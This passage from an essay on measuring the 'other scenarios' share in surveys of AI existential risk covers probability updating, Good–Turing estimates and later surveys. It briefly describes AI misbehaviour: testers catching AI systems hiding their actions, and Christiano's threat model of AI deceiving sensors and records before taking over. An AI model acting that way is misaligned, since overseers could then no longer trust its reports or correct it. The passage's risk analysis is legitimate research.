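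Karni and Vierø also allow for this case, which they call a decreasing sense of ignorance. They give the example of exploration, in which fewer regions of the Earth and the solar system remained to be explored as people discovered new ones. They define the change through bets. Suppose the patient with the new medication, who was indifferent at 85 red balls, learns of a side effect, adds it to her list and considers the same bets again. Her probability for an unforeseen result has fallen from 15% to 10% if she is now indifferent at 90 red balls, and has risen to 20% if she is indifferent at 80.

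Earman's objection about using up the residual applies here, because after a second discovery assigned 8%, the researcher would not have enough left for a third. If she expects several more discoveries of this size, either her original 20% was too low or some of their probability will have to come from outside the residual.

### The new scenario was already on the list

The coup could also be a more specific version of a scenario she had already counted. The 2020 survey's broad definition of misuse, for example, covers people who use their company's systems to seize power. On that definition, the coup's 8 points come out of her 24% for misuse, and her residual stays at 20%.

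If the survey had defined misuse as terrorism, however, the coup would have belonged under "other", and her discovery would have reduced her residual to 12%, even though she would have learned the same amount in either survey.

Her total for misuse may not stay at 24%. She might conclude from the coup scenario that misuse is more dangerous than she thought, and describing a specific case tends to raise people's estimates anyway.

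### Everything gives way in proportion

A more radical discovery is a scenario outside everything the respondent had in mind, including what she meant by "other". The option on the questionnaire covers whatever the list leaves out, but her own leftover category may be narrower. If she gave 20% to "other" with only slow economic and social breakdowns in mind, for example, a sudden coup would be a true expansion of the possibilities she had considered.

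In that case she has no probability in reserve for the new scenario. Romanovskiy explains that someone whose probabilities already total 100% would have to give the new possibility zero, and that under Bayes' rule, evidence can never raise a probability of zero. She has to take the 8 points from her old probabilities, most simply by multiplying each by 0.92. Her residual then falls from 20% to 18.4%.

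The principle behind this is a fixed-ratio rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that she already took seriously, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after the discovery, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

She still thinks takeover is two and a half times as likely as war. The rule is appealing because hearing about a new possibility often gives us no information about the relative likelihood of the old ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same idea to sampling, where drawing an unfamiliar object should not change the relative chances of drawing two familiar ones.

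The 18.4% needs a further assumption, however. When Karni and Vierø allow for unforeseen results, they prove that ratios stay fixed among the possibilities a person could fully describe and, separately, among those she could not. They don't fix the ratio between the two groups. The researcher could therefore follow their rule, keep her residual at 20%, and reduce takeover, misuse and war to 36%, 21.6% and 14.4%. The original scenarios would then total 72%, leaving 8% for the coup. These totals are the same as when the coup was a kind of misuse, but in that case all 8 points came from misuse.

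The fixed-ratio rule also has counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him. An affair should now seem less likely relative to ordinary friendship, because the party would also explain what he saw. Similarly, if the researcher gave takeover 40% mainly because testers had caught AI systems hiding their actions, the coup offers another explanation, that somebody had told the systems to hide them. Takeover should then lose a larger share of its probability than war.

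Steele and Stefánsson also discuss a coin example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 50% to heads and 50% to a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 10% and keep heads and lion equal, heads drops to 45%, which is absurd for a fair coin. The 10% should come entirely from the lion. The same would apply if the researcher had equated misuse with terrorism and then realised that a coup is misuse too. Terrorism should give up the 8 points, so its ratio to takeover should change.

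*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) separates awareness growth into two stages, partly because of cases like Mahtani's. People first revise which possibilities they recognise, then extend their probabilities to the new ones. On this approach, the researcher would decide whether the coup is a kind of misuse before doing any arithmetic. Like Roussos, Romanovskiy thinks the fixed-ratio rule has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure.

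### The discovery shows how much the field overlooks

Karni and Vierø give the discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA as examples of an increasing sense of ignorance. Both settled some questions and opened up whole new areas that scientists had not known they were missing. If the coup scenario also increases the researcher's sense of ignorance, she might raise her residual to 25%. The 8 points for the coup and the 5 extra points for "other" would come from takeover, misuse and war, whose total would fall from 80% to 67%. Under the fixed-ratio rule, each would lose about a sixth of its probability.

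This can be a rational response, because the discovery is also evidence about how thoroughly her field has looked for scenarios. Suppose she thinks the field is equally likely to have been thorough or careless. The original list misses 5% of the probability if the field has been thorough and 35% if it has been careless, which averages to 20%. She also thinks a year's search would have a 5% chance of finding a serious new scenario if the field has been thorough, and a 70% chance if it has been careless.

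| | The search finds a scenario worth 8% | The search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Probability that the field has been careless | 93% | 24% |
| Total outside the original list | 33% | 12.2% |
| Left for "other" | 25% | 12.2% |

Her residual rises when the search succeeds and falls when it fails, contrary to the intuition. The result depends on how much she learns about the field from the search. If a thorough field and a careless one were equally likely to find something, a discovery would give her no information about how much was missing, and her residual would fall to 12%.

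The intuition is still partly right. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle called Awareness Reflection. If a person expects only to become more aware, and not less rational or less informed, her probability for any proposition should equal the probability she expects, on average, to give it afterwards. Someone who breaks this rule values a bet today at more or less than she expects to value it tomorrow, and a bookmaker could profit from the difference. The principle doesn't apply if she expects something like a mind-altering drug to distort her future judgement.

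The researcher obeys this principle. Her total for everything outside the original list will be 33% or 12.2%, and the probability-weighted average is 20%, where she started. But "other" covers less once the coup has its own entry. She has a 37.5% chance of naming a scenario worth 8 points, which lowers her expected residual by 3 points, to 17%. So she should expect her residual to fall a little on average, even though she knows that a discovery would raise it.

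### Estimating the unseen from the rate of discovery

If discoveries are evidence about what remains, it would be useful to have a formula that turned a record of discoveries into a probability. Statisticians have one for sampling problems. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park that had grown out of wartime codebreaking, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If many things in a sample turned up only once, there are probably many others that happened not to turn up at all. The Good–Turing estimate is

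chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a language model that was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model gave six different answers, three of which appeared only once. Dividing those three answers by the 15 attempts gives an estimated 20% chance that the next answer would be new. The true figure in the example was 21%.

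A hypothetical survey asks researchers to describe, in their own words, a catastrophe missing from its list, and collects 40 descriptions of 22 different scenarios. Twelve scenarios appear once, five appear twice, two appear three times and three appear four times. The estimated chance that the next description is of a new scenario is 12/40, or 30%.

A related formula by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new scenarios a second batch of descriptions would add. For a batch of the same size, the prediction is the number of scenarios seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Here that is 12 − 5 + 2 − 3, or 6. Vipulanandan and colleagues warn that the formula can become unstable when the new batch is larger than the original sample. For a batch three times as large, it would predict −198 new scenarios here.

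Other rules give very different answers from the same data. Karni and Vierø mention one that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician De Morgan. It sets the chance of a new kind at 1 divided by the sum of the number of observations, the number of known kinds, and 1. For the imaginary survey that is 1/63, or 1.6%, about a nineteenth of the Good–Turing figure. De Morgan's rule does not use the number of scenarios that appeared only once.

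The Good–Turing estimate is also imprecise in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guaranteed margin of error for the estimate that applies to any independent draws from the same source. With 40 observations and 95% confidence, the margin is 83 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anything from 0% to 100%. Errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but guaranteeing a margin of 10 points would take about 2,600 observations. Even a very large sample may not distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small proportional error without some assumption about the sampled distribution.

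With free-text answers, the estimate also depends on how someone sorts them. If a second reader decided that eight of the twelve scenarios mentioned once were four scenarios, each worded two ways, only the other four would still count as mentioned once, and the estimate would drop from 30% to 10%.

The larger problem is that the 30% estimates the chance that the next description will be new, whereas a residual is the chance that the catastrophe itself will be of an unlisted kind. A biologist who often catches the same species has evidence that it is common, because common species are more likely to be caught. Survey answers contain no such evidence, because they are a sample of ideas and nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes. The twelve scenarios that appeared once could all be extremely unlikely, or one of them could be more likely than the other 21 scenarios combined.

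The descriptions aren't a random sample even of researchers' ideas, because respondents read the same papers and talk to one another. One popular essay could lead 20 of them to describe the same scenario, which would lower the estimate without making an unforeseen catastrophe any less likely. Asking for unusual ideas would probably raise the estimate.

The method can still help show whether another round of questions would add scenarios that someone already has in mind. This is relevant only to the known but unlisted part of the residual, not to the unforeseen part.

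### What people infer from variety

People don't treat every sample the same way when they make this kind of estimate. *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces* (Smithson, 2019) reports preliminary experiments in which participants imagined a game-show host drawing 20 marbles from a bag of thousands and sorting them by colour. They then predicted how many of the next 100 marbles would be of colours they had not yet seen. In a second story, they watched 20 cars at a busy junction and made the same prediction about the next 100. Smithson randomly assigned people to see either 4 colours or 15.

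| | Higher estimates after 15 colours than after 4 | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles | 59% | 38% |
| Cars | 29% | 67% |

Each person saw only one number of colours, so the percentages presumably come from comparing people in the two groups, though Smithson doesn't explain the calculation. A second study replicated only some of the findings, and the tendency to expect more new colours after seeing 15 disappeared. The results are therefore tentative, especially for marbles.

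The Good–Turing formula gives the same answer for marbles and cars. If 20 observations include 15 colours, at least 10 colours must have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new colour is at least 50%. With 4 colours, it is at most 15%. But most people know roughly how many colours cars come in, so after seeing 15 they could reasonably think few were left, whereas a bag of marbles might contain any number. Smithson also thinks people's prior beliefs explain the difference.

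Researchers could disagree about whether naming a new AI scenario should raise or lower the residual. Someone who thinks there are only a dozen or so basic ways for AI to cause a catastrophe will lower it, because each new scenario brings the list closer to complete. Someone who thinks the number is open-ended may raise it, taking the discovery as a sign that many more scenarios remain unlisted. The discovery alone would not show which of them was right.

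In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues studied what happens when people notice gaps in their knowledge. They asked 134 students trivia questions with two possible answers. For three of the questions, the students also listed reasons for their confidence. On those three, they were 67% confident on average but only 62% correct. They then rated each reason from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (about something completely unknown). For each extra point on this scale, average confidence was about 3 percentage points lower and overconfidence about 4 percentage points lower.

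This was only a correlation, and people who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention unknowns. But in two further experiments, Walters and colleagues asked some participants to list unknowns before stating their confidence. This substantially reduced overconfidence, and did so more than the standard technique of asking people to consider reasons for a different answer. It lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident.

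Learning about the coup might similarly make the researcher notice how much she doesn't know about AI companies, and make her less confident in her original answers. But this would not necessarily raise her residual. Walters and colleagues expect people who notice unknowns to move towards an equal split among the available answers. With takeover, misuse, war, the coup and "other" on the list, an equal share is 20%, so a residual of 20% would not change while the other answers moved closer together. The trivia players also knew that one of the answers in front of them was correct and lacked only the facts to pick it, while a survey respondent may lack a whole scenario.

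### When a fall would be informative

A residual can stay the same or rise even as the researcher learns more. She learns about the coup in every row of the first table, but her residual stays at 20% in one row and rises to 25% in another.

A fall in her residual doesn't by itself show that knowledge has grown, either. It would also fall if a survey listed a scenario she already knew and had been counting under "other", or if she stopped worrying about surprises, with or without a good reason.

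A fall in her residual is easier to interpret if we know where she would have put the coup on the old list. If she would have put it under "other", her total for everything outside the original three scenarios is her new residual plus the coup's 8%. If she would have put it under misuse, the 8% should be left out. This total is useful because, as the last column of the table shows, it stays at 20% when she only fills in part of "other" but rises to 33% when the coup convinces her that the field has missed a lot.

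It would also help to know whether she had heard of the scenario before, and how hard she and her colleagues had looked for others. A residual of 12% is some evidence that the list is nearly complete if it follows a long search that found nothing, but not if it comes from someone who has never looked. If she had never thought of the coup, would have put it under "other", and still gives 20% to everything outside the original three, then the drop in her residual from 20% to 12% does reflect the discovery of a new scenario.

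## Whether the residual has fallen since 2020

The obvious way to find out whether the residual has fallen is to ask similar researchers the 2020 question again, but none of four later surveys covering much of the same ground did so. They asked about overall risk, general beliefs, spending priorities or a fixed set of causes, so they provide no direct comparison with the 2020 median of 20% for "other scenarios". Even a repeat by the original team might not have been comparable, because the designers wrote in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that they would do many things differently if they ran it again.

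### What later surveys asked instead

Clarke told a reader in 2022 that two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 and 2022, had covered the overall chance of very bad outcomes but not scenarios in any detail. Their successor, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asked how likely future advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These answers don't show whether a respondent feared one particular kind of takeover or had no particular cause in mind.

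Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and how well they knew various technical concepts. Field noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, although the 2020 survey had collected some. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of Field's experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. People who don't know the standard arguments probably know few unlisted scenarios either, so any residual they gave would mostly reflect worry about the unforeseen, or guesswork.

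In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They also said whether the field should put more or less effort into several preset categories of risk. Most (73%) wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. On average, they slightly favoured less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. These answers can't be converted into probabilities, because people can want more work on a danger simply because others neglect it.

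The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared one outlook, and that several widely read memos had urged attendees to make AI-enabled takeover a priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If Kulveit is right, the 73% partly reflects how quickly a scenario can gain attention among people who read the same things.

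Only Kauk's own survey asked for the cause of a catastrophe, and its respondents were 241 large language models. Kauk gave them the 2023 question in November 2026 and told them to choose exactly one primary cause from four:

| Cause | Includes | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | AI systems that seek power, deceive people or pursue flawed goals | 88% |
| AI race | Competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control | 10% |
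| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks and thefts at the organisations that develop AI | 1% |
| Malicious use | People who use AI to cause widespread harm | 0% |

Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeated what people have written about AI risk, including the results of earlier surveys, and were not independent judgments. The 88% is also a share of votes, so it is not comparable with the 50% probability that the median respondent in 2020 gave to the three misaligned-AI scenarios. If every model assigned rogue AI a 40% chance of being the cause and each alternative 20%, rogue AI would get all the votes.

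Kauk's list has no "other" option, so the residual is zero by design. A model that gave an unlisted cause a 60% probability would still have to choose one of the four listed, and its answer would look the same as that of a model that gave unlisted causes no probability. The apparent drop from 20% in the 2020 survey to zero six years later may therefore reflect only the change in the questionnaire.

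Kauk's categories are also broad enough to include scenarios that the 2020 list left out. For example, "AI race" includes companies automating work until people depend on AI, and evolutionary pressures among AI systems eventually displacing humanity. In 2020, a respondent worried about either could reasonably have put it under "other". People with the same beliefs would therefore likely assign less probability to a catch-all added to Kauk's list than to the one in 2020.

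### Residuals worked out by subtraction

When respondents estimate both the overall risk and the risk from each named cause, subtracting the named risks from the total gives an implied residual. This is possible for two surveys, from 2008 and 2022. Both cover human extinction from any cause, so they are at best indirect evidence about unlisted AI scenarios.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected best guesses from participants at a conference in Oxford. Their median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The medians for eight named causes add up to 17.6%, which leaves 1.4 percentage points, or 7% of the total.

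That 7% depends on how much the causes overlap. Respondents gave 4% to all wars and 1% to nuclear wars, so the sum counts nuclear war twice. Counting it once raises the implied residual to 13% of the total. Respondents also gave 5% to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). If they expected armies to use these weapons in wars, that 5% could cover all three entries, and the implied residual would be 34%.

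Sandberg and Bostrom also invited participants to add risks of their own. The suggestions included a totalitarian world government, asteroid impacts, physics experiments and "unknowable threats". So at least one participant in 2008 wanted to record dangers they knew they couldn't identify, while others had specific unlisted dangers in mind. The implied residual combines both. Missing answers may also distort it, since Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blanks and suspected that some of them meant zero.

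The second survey is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent several months of 2022 making predictions and trying to change one another's minds. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates for the rest of the century:

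| | Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Sum of the named causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |
| Implied residual, as a share of the total | 12% | 53% |

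The same group thus left an eighth of the total for unnamed causes of catastrophe and more than half for those of extinction. One possible reason is that familiar dangers such as nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity but would be unlikely to kill nearly everyone, so extinction might well have an unfamiliar cause. But the 53% could also come from rounding. A forecaster who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% without checking it against her much smaller estimates for each cause. If she had written 0.5%, the implied residual would have been 6%.

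Small probabilities also depend heavily on how a survey asks for them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a test on members of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants. Even a much smaller effect could exceed a residual of half a percentage point.

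The experts' median for total extinction risk was 6%. AI experts gave 3% to AI, nuclear experts gave 0.55% to nuclear weapons, and biorisk experts gave 1.01% to pathogens. These add up to 4.56%, which leaves 24% of the total for other causes. But no single person held this combination of views, and specialists may rate the danger they study higher than other experts do, which would shrink the implied residual.

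Williams discusses a similar mismatch in the tournament's questions about disease. Experts gave pathogens a much higher overall risk than superforecasters, but the two groups' estimates for specific pathways, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons, were fairly similar. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for the pathways. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of pathways that the tournament left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. Subtracting the pathway estimates from the overall estimate can't show which explanation is right, so the implied residual is evidence about unlisted causes only to the extent that people made their answers consistent.

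On the full lists, the implied residual rises from between 7% and 34% in 2008 to 53% for superforecasters in 2022, but the 2022 list was shorter. It had no entry for nanotechnology, which received 5.5 of the 19 points in 2008, or for wars without nuclear weapons. A fairer comparison uses only the dangers named in both years: AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

| | Total extinction risk | AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics | Everything else, as a share of the total |
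|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | 19% | 8.1% | 57% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.47% | 53% |
| Experts, 2022 | 6% | 4.6% | 24% |

Between 2008 and 2022, the share for everything else hardly changes if the 2022 figure comes from superforecasters, but falls by more than half if it comes from experts. The experts are probably more like the 2008 conference attendees, so this is a little evidence of a fall. Much of the fall comes from AI, whose share of the total rose from about a quarter to a half. That would mean people had become more worried about a danger already on the list, not that they had discovered the missing ones.

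The missing entry for nanotechnology shows that dangers can be removed from a list as well as added. A forecaster who still worried about nanotechnology in 2022 would have had to include it in her total without naming it, so her implied residual would have grown even though she had thought of no new dangers.

### Votes for the likeliest disaster

LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, has asked its readers more than once which disaster is most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100. According to *2011 Survey Results*, eight named disasters received 985 votes from 1,090 respondents. The other 105 people, just under 10%, either had something else in mind or skipped the question, and the results don't show how many did each. In the next year's survey, the same eight disasters accounted for about 92% of answers, leaving 8%. The difference could come entirely from a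 few more people answering the question.

A vote is also a poor measure of a residual. Suppose every reader thinks a bioengineered pandemic has a 25% chance of being the cause, "something else" has a 20% chance, and each remaining disaster has less. "Something else" would then get no votes. If every reader later moved three points to it from the pandemic, it would get 100% of the vote.

The mix of readers affects the votes too. One reader analysed the 2011 data and found that people with closer ties to the forum were more likely to name unfriendly AI. The result could therefore change if many new members joined, even if nobody changed their mind.

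### Threat models written up since August 2020

Even without repeating the survey, we can ask how researchers in 2020 would have classified the scenarios described since then. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* mentions two "failure stories" that appeared shortly before it was published, one by Andrew Critch and one by Paul Christiano. Other writers have added at least five more threat models. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside described organisational accidents in 2023, in the overview from which Kauk took the four causes. Kasirzadeh described an "accumulative" catastrophe in 2024. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual disempowerment, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about AI-enabled coups, and Bales about polycrisis.

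| Threat model | Year | Likely place on the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Critch: companies run by AI compete until they use up resources that humans need to live | 2021 | "Other", or part 1 of "What failure looks like" |
| Christiano: AI systems produce results that look good to people, and eventually deceive the sensors and records people rely on | 2021 | Part 1, or part 2 if the systems take over |
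| Organisational accidents: a developer with poor safety practices loses control of a system or lets someone steal it | 2023 | Depends on what happens next |
| Accumulative catastrophe: many moderate harms weaken society until it cannot recover | 2024 | "Other" |
| Gradual disempowerment: institutions stop serving people once they no longer need human work or consent | 2025 | "Other", or part 1 |
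| AI-enabled coups: a small group uses AI to seize power | 2025 | Misuse |
| Polycrisis: several harms from AI make one another worse | 2025 | "Other" |

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to classify. Like part 1 of "What failure looks like", it ends with people permanently losing influence, but the survey's description of part 1 requires AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of the ones people care about. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, because a government that no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to listen to its citizens. On a strict reading, it belongs under "other", but many respondents would probably have read the description loosely and chosen part 1, because people tend to stretch listed categories to cover doubtful cases.

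Critch's story raises the same difficulty. Readers will recognise part 1 in it if they see profit and output as easily measured goals, but not if they think competition is the real cause. An organisational accident fits "Superintelligence" if a leaked system takes over the world, and misuse if terrorists steal the system and use it.

AI-enabled coups and Christiano's story fit the old list fairly well, but polycrisis and accumulative catastrophe do not. Whether the rest fit depends on interpretation. Listing all seven in a survey today should shift some probability away from "other", and some away from misuse and part 1.

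It is less clear that any of the seven came as a surprise. Respondents' comments in 2020 already included ideas close to accumulative catastrophe, polycrisis and gradual disempowerment. The later papers developed these ideas much further and made them more widely known, but they provide little information about the part of the residual meant for unforeseen catastrophes.

So if the survey were repeated with the original list, the residual might well rise. A researcher who had never considered gradual disempowerment in 2020 may since have read about it, and if she reads part 1 strictly, she can only count it under "other". Listing it by name would probably make her residual smaller again.

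### What a respondent in 2015 would have needed

Four of the five scenarios on the 2020 list had been written up only recently. The misuse scenario came from a 2016 piece by Holden Karnofsky, war from a 2018 report by Allan Dafoe, and two others from Christiano's 2019 essay. The fifth, "Superintelligence", came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. A 2015 survey that listed only scenarios with a detailed write-up might have offered just "Superintelligence" and "other".

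This makes it possible to ask how large a residual somebody would have needed in 2015 to agree with the answers of 2020. Take a respondent who gives 15% to each of the five scenarios and 25% to "other", which is close to the means in the survey. If she had held the same views all along, her residual would have fallen steeply as the list grew:

| Most recent addition to the list | Year | Her residual |
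|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 2014 | 85% |
| Misuse | 2016 | 70% |
| War | 2018 | 55% |
| "What failure looks like", parts 1 and 2 | 2019 | 25% |

The published results support a figure in this range. The middle half of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5% to 20%, so if each respondent's answers added up to 100%, they would have needed to leave 80% to 95% for "other" on the 2015 list. By the standards of 2020, a researcher who left only 20% in 2015 would have left far too little. Ord makes the same kind of argument about the scientists of 1930, over a gap of ninety years rather than five.

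The calculation is weak because it treats the date a scenario was written up as the date someone first thought of it. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* makes the more careful claim that almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become "salient" only in the previous four years or so. People had certainly thought about some of these dangers before. Participants at the 2008 conference suggested totalitarian world government and high-tech war against societies that depend on fragile computer systems, though not necessarily with AI in mind. A well-read researcher in 2015 could probably have described catastrophes from misuse and war, so the 30 points for them would have covered dangers that were known but unlisted.

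The residual also depends on how broad the categories are. If the 2015 survey had offered "AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future" instead of the narrower "Superintelligence", a respondent might have put both of Christiano's scenarios there without having thought of either. That category would have received 45 points and misuse and war 30, leaving 25 for "other". She still gave "other" 25 points in 2020, though she could presumably describe some of the scenarios behind them.

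The amount that someone in 2015 should have reserved for the truly unforeseen could therefore be anywhere from well under 25% to perhaps 55%. The higher figure applies if Christiano's two scenarios would have been new to her and fitted nothing on her list. These figures all assume the views of 2020 were correct. Researchers may have given too much weight to scenarios they had only just read about, in which case the older list was missing less than they thought.

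The 2020 survey's only direct evidence of how views had changed is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in AI safety or governance. The survey's designers suggest that these people may now think other scenarios are more likely to happen first. They may be just as convinced as before of the premises of "Superintelligence", such as a very rapid increase in one system's abilities.

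Suppose a researcher once gave "Superintelligence" a 40% chance of destroying humanity's future, but now sees a 25% chance that a war or some other catastrophe will destroy it first. If she changes nothing else, her estimate for "Superintelligence" falls to 75% of 40%, or 30%.

If the designers are right, some of the probability for the newer scenarios came from one that was already on the list. This is what Earman expected of new scientific theories, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every new scenario takes its probability from "other". But the 69% does not show where the probability went. Some respondents may have moved it to scenarios they could name, some to the unforeseen, and some may have become more optimistic about AI. The figure also depends on memory, because nobody had recorded the earlier estimates. A respondent who started in 2019 was looking back over a much shorter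 period than one who started in 2010.

### Changes in who answers

The median estimate of overall risk was 10% among the safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020, 5% among the AI researchers in 2023 and 25% among the summit attendees in 2026. Much of the change probably comes from surveying different groups, and the questions also differed.

Field asked respondents how much they agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of Field's sample, whereas the 2020 survey went almost entirely to people who worked on AI safety or governance.

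The mean residual could shift in the same way even within one profession. Suppose technical researchers leave 15% for "other" on average and governance researchers leave 25%. A survey with equal numbers of each has a mean residual of 20%. If three-quarters of the next survey's respondents are technical researchers, the mean drops to 17.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Returning to the same organisations would be a hard way to avoid such shifts, since the Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff received the 2020 survey, closed in 2024. If the same individuals are surveyed again, some will not reply. Williams reports that 14 biorisk experts and 89 superforecasters completed the first questionnaire in the 2022 tournament, while 7 experts and 73 superforecasters completed the last one a few months later.

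## How to build a leftover option that can be compared over time

The surveys since 2020 are hard to compare because each team wrote its own question for its own purpose. A team that wants to compare results over time has to plan the second wave before it runs the first. The catch-all option has to keep its meaning when researchers name new scenarios, and researchers have to be able to tell from respondents' answers what kind of doubt the probability they give it represents.

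### Free text before the list

The questionnaire should open with blank boxes where respondents write in their own scenarios. Once respondents have read five scenarios, neither they nor the survey team can tell which ones they would have thought of unprompted. Rethink Priorities provided three boxes in its poll on human extinction, and nearly everyone filled all three, so the number of boxes partly determines the number of answers. An expert survey could offer three boxes and tell respondents that filling one is enough. People who struggle to fill every box may take the difficulty as a sign that little is missing, as some of Ofir's participants seemed to do.

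After the respondent has seen the list, the software should show her each of her own descriptions again and ask whether it falls inside a listed scenario, partly inside one, or outside them all, and how many points she would give it. The comments in 2020 did not provide this information.

Somebody then has to categorize the descriptions. Rethink Priorities used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to put each answer into one of 20 categories, rate how well it fitted, and check the choice in a separate pass. People then checked every answer by hand, which they found much faster than coding from scratch because they could sort the answers by category and by how uncertain the model's choice was. Under the written rules for common cases, "diseases" counted as a pandemic but "cancer" did not. Seventy-five researchers would write at most 225 descriptions, so two people could code them all without a model.

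The boxes where respondents write in scenarios have to come before the probability questions in every wave. Writing scenarios down probably affects the probabilities people give afterwards, and a team that added the boxes in its second wave could mistake that effect for a change of opinion.

### Wording for the three parts

The list comes next, with a single catch-all line at the end. The instruction might read: "Assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI has happened. Divide 100 points among these causes according to how likely each is to be the one that happened. Enter 0 if you see no real chance. Leave a box empty only if you do not wish to answer." The last two sentences are meant to stop respondents from leaving a box blank to mean zero, which Sandberg and Bostrom suspected had happened in 2008.

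A second screen takes whatever the respondent gave to the catch-all and asks her to divide it:

| Part of the residual | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Known but unlisted | "Scenarios I could describe in a few sentences and that none of the descriptions covers" |
| Ill-fitting | "Mixtures of listed scenarios in which no single one would have been enough, and cases that a description only partly covers" |
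| Unforeseen | "Scenarios I could not describe today well enough for someone to add them to the list" |

Putting all three catch-all lines on the first screen would be simpler than asking for their total first, but it would probably inflate the residual, because people drift towards an equal split of whatever options they see. Suppose a respondent believes unlisted scenarios deserve 23%, and her answers are pulled halfway to an equal split. If the screen shows five scenarios and one catch-all line, she reports about 20%. With three catch-all lines, she reports about 30%, because an equal split would give those lines 37.5% between them.

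The same tendency to split points evenly will affect the second screen. Someone with 20 points and no strong views may enter 7, 7 and 6. The team can estimate the size of this effect by giving a random group only two lines, one for scenarios they can describe and one for scenarios they can't. If that group assigns many more points to scenarios they can't describe than respondents with three lines do, the number of lines is influencing the answers.

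The numbers on each screen have to add up. A running total helps. For example, the form for Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) shows forecasters how much probability they still have to assign. The software should not fill in the missing points, since that would record a belief nobody stated. If a respondent wants to change her total after seeing the second screen, the team should keep both figures.

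Future surveys need to drop the 2020 instruction to skip any scenario considered for less than an hour, because it leaves gaps in the totals. Respondents could instead mark the scenarios they have hardly thought about. For unforeseen scenarios, they could also give the lowest and highest probabilities they find reasonable, because some will think no single number is justified.

Catastrophes that combine several scenarios need an explicit rule, and keeping the rule the same in every survey matters more than which rule the team chooses. One possible rule is to count a catastrophe under a listed scenario if that scenario would have caused it without the others. If more than one scenario would have, the catastrophe counts under the earliest. If none would have, it counts under "other". The 2020 descriptions left unclear where to count a war that ends with a hostile AI in control. Under this rule,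 it counts as AI takeover if humanity would have recovered from the war alone. A combination of misuse, war and economic collapse counts under "other" if none of them would have been fatal alone.

### A list with a date on it

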